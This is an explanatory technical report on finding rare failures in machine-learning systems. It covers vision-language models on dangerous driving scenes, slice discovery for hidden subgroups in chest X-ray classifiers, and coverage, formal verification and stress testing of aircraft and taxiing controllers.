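| Model | What is unusual? | What is dangerous? | Describe the frames | Explain your yes or no | Find the corner case, given a definition | Yes or no alone |
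|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.4 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 18.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 72.0 |
| MiniCPM4.5 (8B) | 13.3 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 87.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-RS (7B) | 6.1 | 14.9 | 11.6 | – | 7.5 | – |

GPT-5's 46.52% is the highest explanation score on any prompt. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high when it had to justify a verdict as when it was asked only what was unusual. Most models did worst when the prompt asked only for a description and didn't hint at danger. A car's monitoring system would face a similar task, because nobody tells it when to expect a hazard.

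Averaged over the five prompts, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored only slightly higher (20.7%) than a version with about a thirtieth as many parameters (18.5%). The best of the models specialised for driving averaged 10.0%. In tests on one small model, three methods meant to reduce invented details raised its average by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models were missing events because too few frames showed them. For 823 clips in which the event lasted less than half the running time, they took all 16 frames from the event. GPT-5's average score rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and its explanation score rose from 47.4% to 51.4%. It did slightly worse on the question about what was unusual, perhaps because the frames no longer showed the normal driving around the event for comparison.

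Some models missed the hazard, and others reported one that wasn't there. Gemini-3-Flash missed a motorbike riding against the traffic and reported an illegal U-turn by a car that was driving normally. Other models described real collisions as near misses. Not every wrong answer would lead to unsafe driving. When a pedestrian stepped into the road at night, one model reported a cyclist suddenly crossing. DeepSeek-V3 correctly marked this answer as a mismatch, but a car that braked for the reported cyclist would also have braked for the pedestrian.

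### Why the yes-or-no score means little

The score of 97.8% for detecting danger is much higher than the 46.5% for explaining it, but all 1,709 clips contain a corner case, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% on detection and beat all 25 models. MiniCPM4.5 beats the largest Qwen3-VL by 15 percentage points on detection, although its explanations are worse on every prompt. The wording of the prompt, "What unusual or dangerous event is happening in this scene?", also encourages a "yes". Without clips of ordinary driving, nobody can calculate how often a model would raise a false alarm.

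The low scores for explanations also need careful interpretation. The judge accepts only the event in the reference description, so a model gets no credit for identifying a different, genuine hazard in the same clip. Some categories are also less obviously dangerous than others. In 134 clips, the event is another car or a truck overtaking the car with the camera, which a model might reasonably treat as normal driving.

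The models Manalu and colleagues used, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini-3-Flash, are also no longer the strongest available. The benchmark is good evidence that capable models of that generation could not reliably explain a dangerous scene. Models have improved considerably since then, so the best models of late 2026 might do much better.

### Vision-language models as a filter for driving logs

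A test that included ordinary scenes gave more encouraging results. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could detect anomalies in still images. They define an anomaly as familiar objects in an unsafe or confusing arrangement, such as a truck carrying traffic lights that a car might mistake for working signals. Their main test set, built on CODA, has 1,020 images, half of them normal.

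When asked a plain yes-or-no question, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time and found 70% of the anomalies, while GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and found 77%. Brusnicki and colleagues then had models describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the surroundings separately before deciding. This raised an older Gemini model's accuracy from 73% to 85% and the share of anomalies it found from 62% to 90%.

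Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, did best after further training on other images from the same collection. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 93.8%, and it found 90.8% of the anomalies, taking 0.08 seconds per image. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini favours the small model, because it had learned from thousands of examples what these labellers counted as an anomaly. Li and colleagues had chosen CODA's scenes because they contained corner cases, but Brusnicki and colleagues applied a different standard and labelled about 39% of the images they reviewed as normal, perhaps because a driver would expect some of the objects, such as a traffic cone at roadworks.

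The test set is half normal, so those figures mean the model wrongly flags about 3.2% of normal images. On a real road, almost every image is normal. If anomalies were as rare as Waymo's long-tail scenes, a million images would include about 300 anomalies. The model would find 272 of them and raise about 32,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At ten images a second, a car would get a false alarm about every three seconds.

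The same error rate is much less of a problem when searching driving logs. The model would discard about 97% of the images and keep nine-tenths of the anomalies, and people or a second filter could check the images it kept. It would also have its own biases, since weather and lighting anomalies were the hardest for it to detect. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because even the normal images in this test came from a collection of unusual scenes. Testing the model on a sample of ordinary driving would be enough to measure that rate.

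## Chest X-rays: finding the subgroups that an average score hides

Rare driving scenes are often easier to find because they look unusual. In a medical dataset, the images that a model handles badly may look ordinary and share a trait that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Their main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

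The network came from earlier work on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network reported a collapse, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't.

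A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, and a collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated. The network did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed an alert because an untreated collapse can kill.

### How the average conceals the gap

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the test set's collapsed lungs. If both groups are compared with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's share:

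0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906

The untreated patients' AUC is 0.17 lower than the treated patients', but it pulls the overall figure down by only 0.034.

The published overall AUC of 0.87 would require a drain share of about 59%, so the figures are not quite consistent. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used other labels for the same dataset, and by those labels 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a collapsed lung had a drain. The size of the untreated group is therefore uncertain, although later studies found the same weakness.

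Choosing models by their average score can even widen the gap between treated and untreated patients. Suppose a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs already treated with a drain and 50% of untreated ones. In 100 cases, 80 of them treated, it finds 76 + 10 = 86. A new version that detects 99% and 40% finds about 79 + 8 = 87. Its overall score is higher, but it misses two more untreated patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of the missed ones were among the 81 through the neck of the thigh bone.

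They compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, but they may leave out one that matters. A person can review the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can also cluster the images by the network's activations. For X-rays showing collapsed lungs, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images showed drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. For X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, clustering did not separate the images with metal implants (29% of one cluster and 26% of the other), although the network's accuracy clearly differed between images with and without implants.

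### How Domino finds and names a slice

Slice discovery automates this kind of search. A slice is a subgroup that shares a describable trait and on which the model does worse than average. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that needs only the images, their true labels and the model's outputs. It has three steps:

1. A separate network converts each image into a list of numbers, z. This network has learned from pairs of images and texts, such as X-rays and radiologists' reports, to place matching pairs close together.
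2. A clustering algorithm groups the images by their position z, true label y and the model's prediction ŷ.
3. The method compares each cluster with a long list of phrases and chooses the phrase that fits best.

The second step assumes that every image comes from one of several slices. It adjusts the slices until the data are as probable as possible, where the score for one image is

sum over slices j of P(j) · P(z | j) · [P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j)]^γ

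The constant γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. Suppose the model missed a collapsed lung in an image whose appearance puts it midway between two equally common clusters. The model missed 90% of the collapsed lungs in one cluster and 30% in the other. With γ = 1, the image is three times as likely to belong to the high-error cluster as to the other. With γ = 10, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which outweighs all but a large difference in appearance. A high γ therefore groups errors together efficiently but may group images that have little else in common.

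To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average position of the slice's main class from the average position of the slice, then picks the phrase whose position is closest in direction to the difference. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of collapsed lungs might be "pneumothorax", which describes the whole class.

### Results on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted known ones. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, one subgroup was rare in the training data. In others, a trait such as a chest tube was correlated with the diagnosis, or one subgroup had many wrong labels. Some settings used trained models, and others used simulated predictions, which let them make all errors outside the planted weaknesses random.

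Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For chest X-rays with simulated predictions, an average of 7.65 of the ten images it ranked as most likely to belong to a slice were from the planted one. This measure, precision at 10, doesn't show how much of the planted slice Domino found. On photographs, Domino's top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security.

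Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested Domino independently in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Domino found 64% of the weaknesses planted in models of simple synthetic images, and 7% of the slices it reported were false. On real photographs it found 38%, even with a more lenient standard for success. Their own method, PlaneSpot, found 88% on the synthetic images and 48% on the photographs. Both methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, as a real one probably does.

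### When a slice misleads

A slice may be easy to describe and still be misleading. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a search for errors returns only the other 10%, someone looking at the slice could wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

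By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a slice were no more likely to be correct than the rest, so these results give no reason to trust a description just because it fits. Three people examined each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Radiologists might do better with X-rays.

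A slice can also have low accuracy by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, and someone divides 2,000 images at random into 100 groups of 20. About four groups will contain at least five errors, an accuracy of 75% or less. Clustering on errors makes such chance groups more likely. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares statistical corrections for testing many slices at once. A simpler safeguard is to find the slices in one set of images and measure their error rates in another.

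In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino to find subgroups in real chest X-rays. They tested a model that detected enlarged hearts on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was around 90% on most of the 15 discovered subgroups, but below 60% on some. Grouping patients by recorded traits such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. The weak subgroups did not match any of those traits, so a doctor would still not know which patients were at risk. The clustering used the model's own probabilities, so some of these subgroups may simply contain the images on which the model had low confidence.

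Olesen and colleagues went further by testing the explanations that their slices suggested. Their method found the chest-drain problem again in two datasets. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, it pointed to heart-monitor cables. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the sampled X-rays in the worst slice showed cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of those in the worst slice and 99% in the best. The model had apparently learned to treat cables as a sign of the disease.

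The slices also helped explain why pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women. When Olesen and colleagues used a test set in which the same proportion of men and women had chest drains, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. This is stronger evidence than a description of the slices alone, because they changed the suspected cause and the effect largely disappeared.

### Language models that propose descriptions

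Domino can only choose from a prepared list of phrases, whereas in *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) a language model proposes the explanations. The method compares the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, then finds the 100 sentences from radiology reports that best match the difference. For pneumothorax, many of these sentences mention chest tubes. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, then suggests traits that the classifier may rely on and writes sentences describing each one.

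To test a suggestion, LADDER scores how closely each image matches the sentences. It reports a slice if the images that lack the trait have an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher than their class overall. The pneumothorax classifier correctly classified about 98% of patients with chest tubes and 31% of those without.

The score comes from the classifier's own activations, so the 31% may exaggerate the problem. An X-ray that the classifier misses could score low for "chest tube" even if a tube is visible. In a separate test of repairs, a classifier with ordinary training scored 60.3% on patients without tubes, and retraining the last layer with LADDER's traits raised this to 76.2%.

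Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the technical and patient data stored with mammograms. Its output included a possible age bias, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 and over and younger patients. Accuracy also differed by 10 points between two file formats, one of which stores dark areas as high numbers and the other as low ones. A person looking at the displayed images would not notice the format.

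When a fixed cut-off decides which images have a trait, the choice of cut-off can make a slice appear or vanish. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead checks whether the error rate rises steadily as images match a description more closely. A chance finding is less likely to pass this test.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) replaced the language model with a simple word count. They extended Domino to use reports and stored data as well as images, then listed the words unusually common in each error slice. They planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers: reliance on medical devices, too few side views in training, and wrong labels on frontal views. The table shows the average precision at 10. The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that had the planted trait.

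| Information used | Medical devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Images and stored data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Stored data only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Reports and stored data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| No slicing | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Stored data worked best for side views because they record the view directly. Wrong labels were the hardest weakness to find, and using images alone worked no better than not slicing. The word lists were often informative but needed interpretation. For the wrongly labelled frontal views, the most distinctive word was "portable", because technicians take portable X-rays from the front.

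Hospitals often lack records of traits such as age group and sex. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate these traits from the image and correct the estimates using a small set of patients whose traits are known. The groups are defined by named traits from the start, so doctors can interpret them. Using the groups in training raised the worst group's accuracy on chest X-rays with four of five methods, but lowered it from 77.7% to 74.5% with the method that had been best.

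### Slices as representative corner cases

Ranking handwritten digits by surprise produced individual inputs to examine. A slice such as "collapsed lung without a drain" also has a description, a frequency and an error rate. An engineer can use the description to collect new examples, measure the error rate again, and check whether a fix works on patients whose X-rays were not used to find the problem.

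If the true error rate is about 40%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 370 new X-rays

If such patients make up 1% of a hospital's X-rays, a random sample would need about 37,000 images to include 370 of them. It would be much quicker to search the reports for collapsed lungs and then check those images for drains.

A set with examples from every known slice is representative in that it covers distinct kinds of failure. As with rare driving scenes, calculating an overall error rate requires weighting each slice by its frequency. Those frequencies have to come from the hospital in question, because an emergency department sees more untreated patients than a ward does.

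The model may handle many of the images in a slice well, so not every image in it is a corner case. Slices can also overlap. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that repairing one slice improved accuracy on others that shared some of its traits, so two slices may reflect the same weakness.

### Changes of scanner and exposure

X-ray images also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. A lower radiation dose produces a noisier image because fewer X-ray photons reach the detector. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photons, so halving the dose raises it by about 41%. Software can remove some of the noise, but this can also make details harder to see, according to *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*.

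*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) imitates such differences by adding noise to chest X-rays and by multiplying every pixel by a constant to represent a difference in exposure between scanners. A real change of scanner is more complicated. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* explains that manufacturers process raw images differently. The British screening programme does not routinely keep the raw images, so engineers often can't reprocess an old image to see how another machine would have presented it.

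Small changes affect even the best recent classifiers. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) altered the test X-rays slightly and reran the competing models. It scored them by mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it, averaged over all the diseases. The best model's score fell from 0.5854 to 0.5292, a loss of almost 10%, and most other models also did worse. This average could also hide a gap between subgroups. Noise might hide the faint edge of a collapsed lung but leave a chest drain easy to see, in which case untreated patients, who have no drain, would account for most of the loss.

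In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) searched for slices caused by image quality. They argue that clustering by a network's activations can miss such slices, because training teaches the network to ignore differences between machines. They instead measured how much of each image is broad shading and how much is fine detail, including noise. They trained classifiers on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on images from four sources.

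The classifiers' AUC varied more between groups with different image quality than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes almost twice as much. Differences between hospitals could explain some of this variation, but the AUC also varied between groups within each of the three outside datasets. Grouping images by their balance of shading and detail separated good performance from bad better than grouping them by a measure that also depended on overall signal strength. Sharpness and noise may therefore matter more to these classifiers than a uniform change in exposure.

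X-raying the same patients on two machines would test this directly, but it would expose them to extra radiation. Researchers mostly have to simulate the change or compare different patients, whose illnesses may also differ.

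## Aircraft and robot control: covering conditions, proving stability and searching for failures

Engineers who test a control system in a simulator can vary one condition at a time. If the system takes only a few numbers as input, they can try every combination of conditions or prove that a particular error never occurs. These guarantees are weaker when the input is a camera image. Control adds another difficulty because each output affects the next input.

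### The corners of a flight envelope

In aviation, whether a condition is a corner case depends on the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), regardless of whether the model gets it wrong. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a model used during takeoff. The component that contains the model has to work at speeds from zero to 0.4 times the speed of sound (Mach 0.4) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In their example, there is too little training data for takeoffs below sea level, so the model's own ODD starts at sea level. The same flight condition can therefore be a corner case for the model but not for the component that contains it.

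| Speed and altitude | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Edge case | Ordinary input |
| Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Feasible corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Outside the ODD | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 feet | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The model has to behave correctly at a feasible corner. The infeasible corner should never occur before takeoff, because no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet. An input with those values probably comes from a faulty sensor or a processing error. Kaakai and colleagues would keep such data out of the training set, and the component can check for it in flight.

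The component's ODD is a pentagon, roughly a rectangle without the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet. Cutting off that corner leaves two vertices where only one parameter is at its limit. Engineers can't find these two from a list of minimum and maximum values, so they need the actual shape of the ODD to test every vertex. An oval ODD has no vertices, and so no feasible corner cases.

Some dangerous inputs lie well inside the limits. If a processing error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, the model receives an ordinary-looking input and gives the wrong response. A missing parameter can have the same effect. Air temperature affects the Mach number, so a model that takes only speed and altitude may respond wrongly on a hot day. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect a missing parameter, because engineers who knew which feature to monitor would already have made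 it a parameter.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Testing the limits leaves out most combinations of ordinary values. Ten conditions with two values each, such as day or night and wet or dry, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one test, takes only six tests. In the first test, all ten conditions are off. Each condition is then on in a different set of three of the other five tests, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three tests from five.

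Any two of these sets share at least one test, in which both conditions are on. Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, and these two tests cover "on, off" and "off, on". The first test covers "off, off".

Covering every combination of three conditions takes 12 tests, still far fewer than 1,024. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that the failures they examined in ordinary software needed at most six conditions to coincide. This supports testing small combinations of conditions in conventional programs, which often run the same code whenever the same conditions hold. But a neural network may fail on only a fifth of wet nights, and a single test on a wet night would then have an 80% chance of missing the problem.

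*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* sets a stricter standard by requiring at least one test in every relevant combination. It applies this to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The method divides each input into ranges, called bins.

| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
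|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The full set has 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft's climb rate as fixed and ignoring the previous advice leaves 192,000. The method then removes combinations in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other in the time left. If τ is that time in seconds, the largest difference in altitude that still matters is

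h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + (3,200/60) · τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole range matters. The method also drops cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 combinations. Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of these combinations (2.62%). More simulations of the same kind would mostly repeat what the engineers had already tested, but they can use the list of combinations with no data to see which scenarios to create.

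According to the paper, its reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful for aircraft moving apart, because a faulty system might advise a pilot to turn a safe descent into a climb towards the other aircraft. Leaving out the previous advice is also risky, since the system takes it into account. Including its nine possible values would raise the number of combinations from 76,416 to 687,744.

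Pairwise coverage of the three remaining inputs would take only 6,000 tests, but it could miss most of the dangerous encounters, because whether two aircraft are about to collide depends on altitude, climb rate and time together. Even full coverage requires only one test per combination, and the paper states that this does not establish that the model behaves correctly throughout that combination.

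### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those that tests miss. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype has 45 small networks, each with 300 units. A network's five inputs describe the distance to the other aircraft, the two aircraft's relative directions and their speeds. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn.

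Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The rest of the network consists of weighted sums, so a computer can write the whole network as a set of equations. To prove a property, it adds the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the property, then looks for a solution, which would be an input that breaks the property. If the computer proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every input within the limits.

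The problem is hard because each unit has two cases, one for positive and one for negative numbers. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and in practice it can ignore many units.

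Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close enough and on a collision course. One property of this kind covers an aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to certain inputs can't alter the advice. Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee without requiring the network's equations, but with a small chance of error.

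A proof about one decision doesn't show that the whole encounter ends safely, because the aircraft keep moving and the network keeps giving advice. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move. They calculated every way an encounter could develop and proved some systems safe. When they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

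### How far verification has grown

Most newer tools calculate bounds on the output before they consider separate cases. Suppose a small network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives a bound of 2, which proves nothing. This bound is too loose because the two units can't both be at their maximum. A better method keeps track of x. Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x cancels in the sum, so y is at most 1. When even these bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates new bounds for each.

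In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest contest between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The table gives the sizes of some networks in the contest.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
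| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked on it are much narrower. Some allow a change to only one pixel of one photograph, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters. No one has a comparable formula for "every photograph of a runway", so a tool can't prove that an image classifier always recognises a runway.

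The vision transformers also had to be small. The team that proposed them used fewer layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The contest problems allow each number in a picture to change by up to 1/255. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so an engineer who needs a verifiable network may have to accept a less accurate one.

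A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Claude Code, an AI coding system, wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Many tools analyse a network as if it used exact numbers, but the finished network runs on a computer that rounds them. Ladner and colleagues note that an input extremely close to a decision boundary may break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

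### TaxiNet: errors in a feedback loop

TaxiNet, a network from research at Boeing, estimates an aircraft's position from a camera on its wing. It outputs the distance p from the centreline in metres and the angle θ between the aircraft's heading and the centreline in degrees. A simple rule converts the estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into an angle φ for the nose wheel:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The aircraft then moves according to

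change in p per second = v · sin θ

change in θ per second = (v/L) · tan φ

where v is the speed and L the distance between the front and rear wheels. In a common test, v is 5 metres per second and L is 5 metres.

If the network always overestimates the angle by 5 degrees, the aircraft settles about 3 metres from the centreline (0.44 × 5 / 0.74), where the two terms in the steering rule cancel. This offset persists but doesn't grow, because the estimated distance still changes as the aircraft moves.

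A much smaller error can be worse if the output no longer depends on the aircraft's position. If glare makes the network output 1 metre and 0 degrees for every image, the nose wheel stays turned by 0.74 degrees, so the aircraft curves gently and is 10 metres off the centreline after about 18 seconds. A tester who compared the network's first estimate with the true position would see an error of only 1 metre. As the aircraft drifts, the camera may also show views that were rare in training, which can make the estimates even worse.

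*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tests the whole loop. It uses greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Even at that size, there are too many possible images to check them all, and most would not look like a runway. The researchers therefore trained a generator that produces a plausible image from four numbers: p, θ and two that represent other differences between images. They joined the generator to the steering network to form one network with four inputs.

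Researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions and angles into small cells and calculated limits on the steering for every image that the image generator could produce in each cell. They used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, then repeated the calculation. This proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre.

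The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. A generator with two extra inputs may never produce a patch of snow, an unusual shadow or another aircraft, in which case the proof would not cover them. The researchers measured how well the generator reproduced the range of available images, but this can't detect conditions missing from those images. Atypical corner cases are therefore the most likely to fall outside the guarantee.

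The taxiing problem in Ladner and colleagues' contest uses the same network and the same generator. There, a tool has to prove that in each small region the output y stays close to a linear formula:

A · x + b + lower limit ≤ y ≤ A · x + b + upper limit

where x holds the four inputs. If the proof succeeds, engineers can replace the network with the formula and a known error band when they study the aircraft's movement. Another problem in the contest applies a similar idea to a car. Its generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the tool checks that a second network estimates that distance correctly.

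### Proving stability

In control, stability means that the whole system returns to its target after a disturbance, whereas EASA's condition concerns a single model. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

Suppose an aircraft is x metres from the centreline and each step corrects a fifth of the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong by e, the next distance is

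x′ = x − 0.2 (x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e

With V = x² and no error, V falls to 64% of its previous value at every step. If e can be up to 0.5 metres in either direction, V is certain to fall only while the aircraft is more than 0.5 metres from the centreline. The aircraft therefore ends up within 0.5 metres of the centreline but may never settle on it.

Ladner and colleagues' contest includes this kind of proof for a small four-rotor drone whose movement is described by six numbers. Entrants must determine whether the controller is stable throughout regions where V lies between two given values. To make verification easier, the problem's designers replaced the equations for the drone's flight with a small neural network that approximates them. The proof therefore applies to this approximation, and engineers still have to measure how closely it matches the real drone.

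### Searching for the most likely failure

When a proof is impossible, engineers can search for failures in a simulator. Random simulation takes too long if failures are rare, and a search for any failure may find only very unlikely ones. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

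The search chooses a disturbance x_t at each step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's slow reaction, and aims to maximise

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where p(x_t) is the probability of that disturbance. The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. A learning algorithm gets this sum as its reward, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty shrinks as the run gets closer to one, so the algorithm can improve even before it finds its first failure.

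The objective often favours many small errors over one large error. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway once ten disturbances add up to 10, and each disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, a disturbance of size x contributes −x²/2 to the objective. A single disturbance of 10 contributes −50, while ten disturbances of 1 contribute −5 in total. The second path is far more likely, and no single step in it looks unusual.

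In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to aircraft taxiing. They combined it with verification tools to find image changes that would steer the aircraft off course. The combined method found failures caused by more likely image changes than the methods they compared it with. Analysing these failures also revealed an understandable cause, which gives engineers something to fix beyond one sequence of images.

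The result depends on the probabilities that the engineers assign. If they assume that the error in each image is independent, ten errors in the same direction seem unlikely, but low sun can affect every image for a minute. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, because it may have missed one. A single most likely path is not enough to find representative corner cases, so engineers would have to run the search from many starting conditions and group the failures by cause.

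### Aviation rules in 2026

The European Union does not yet have final aviation rules for learned components. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's article.

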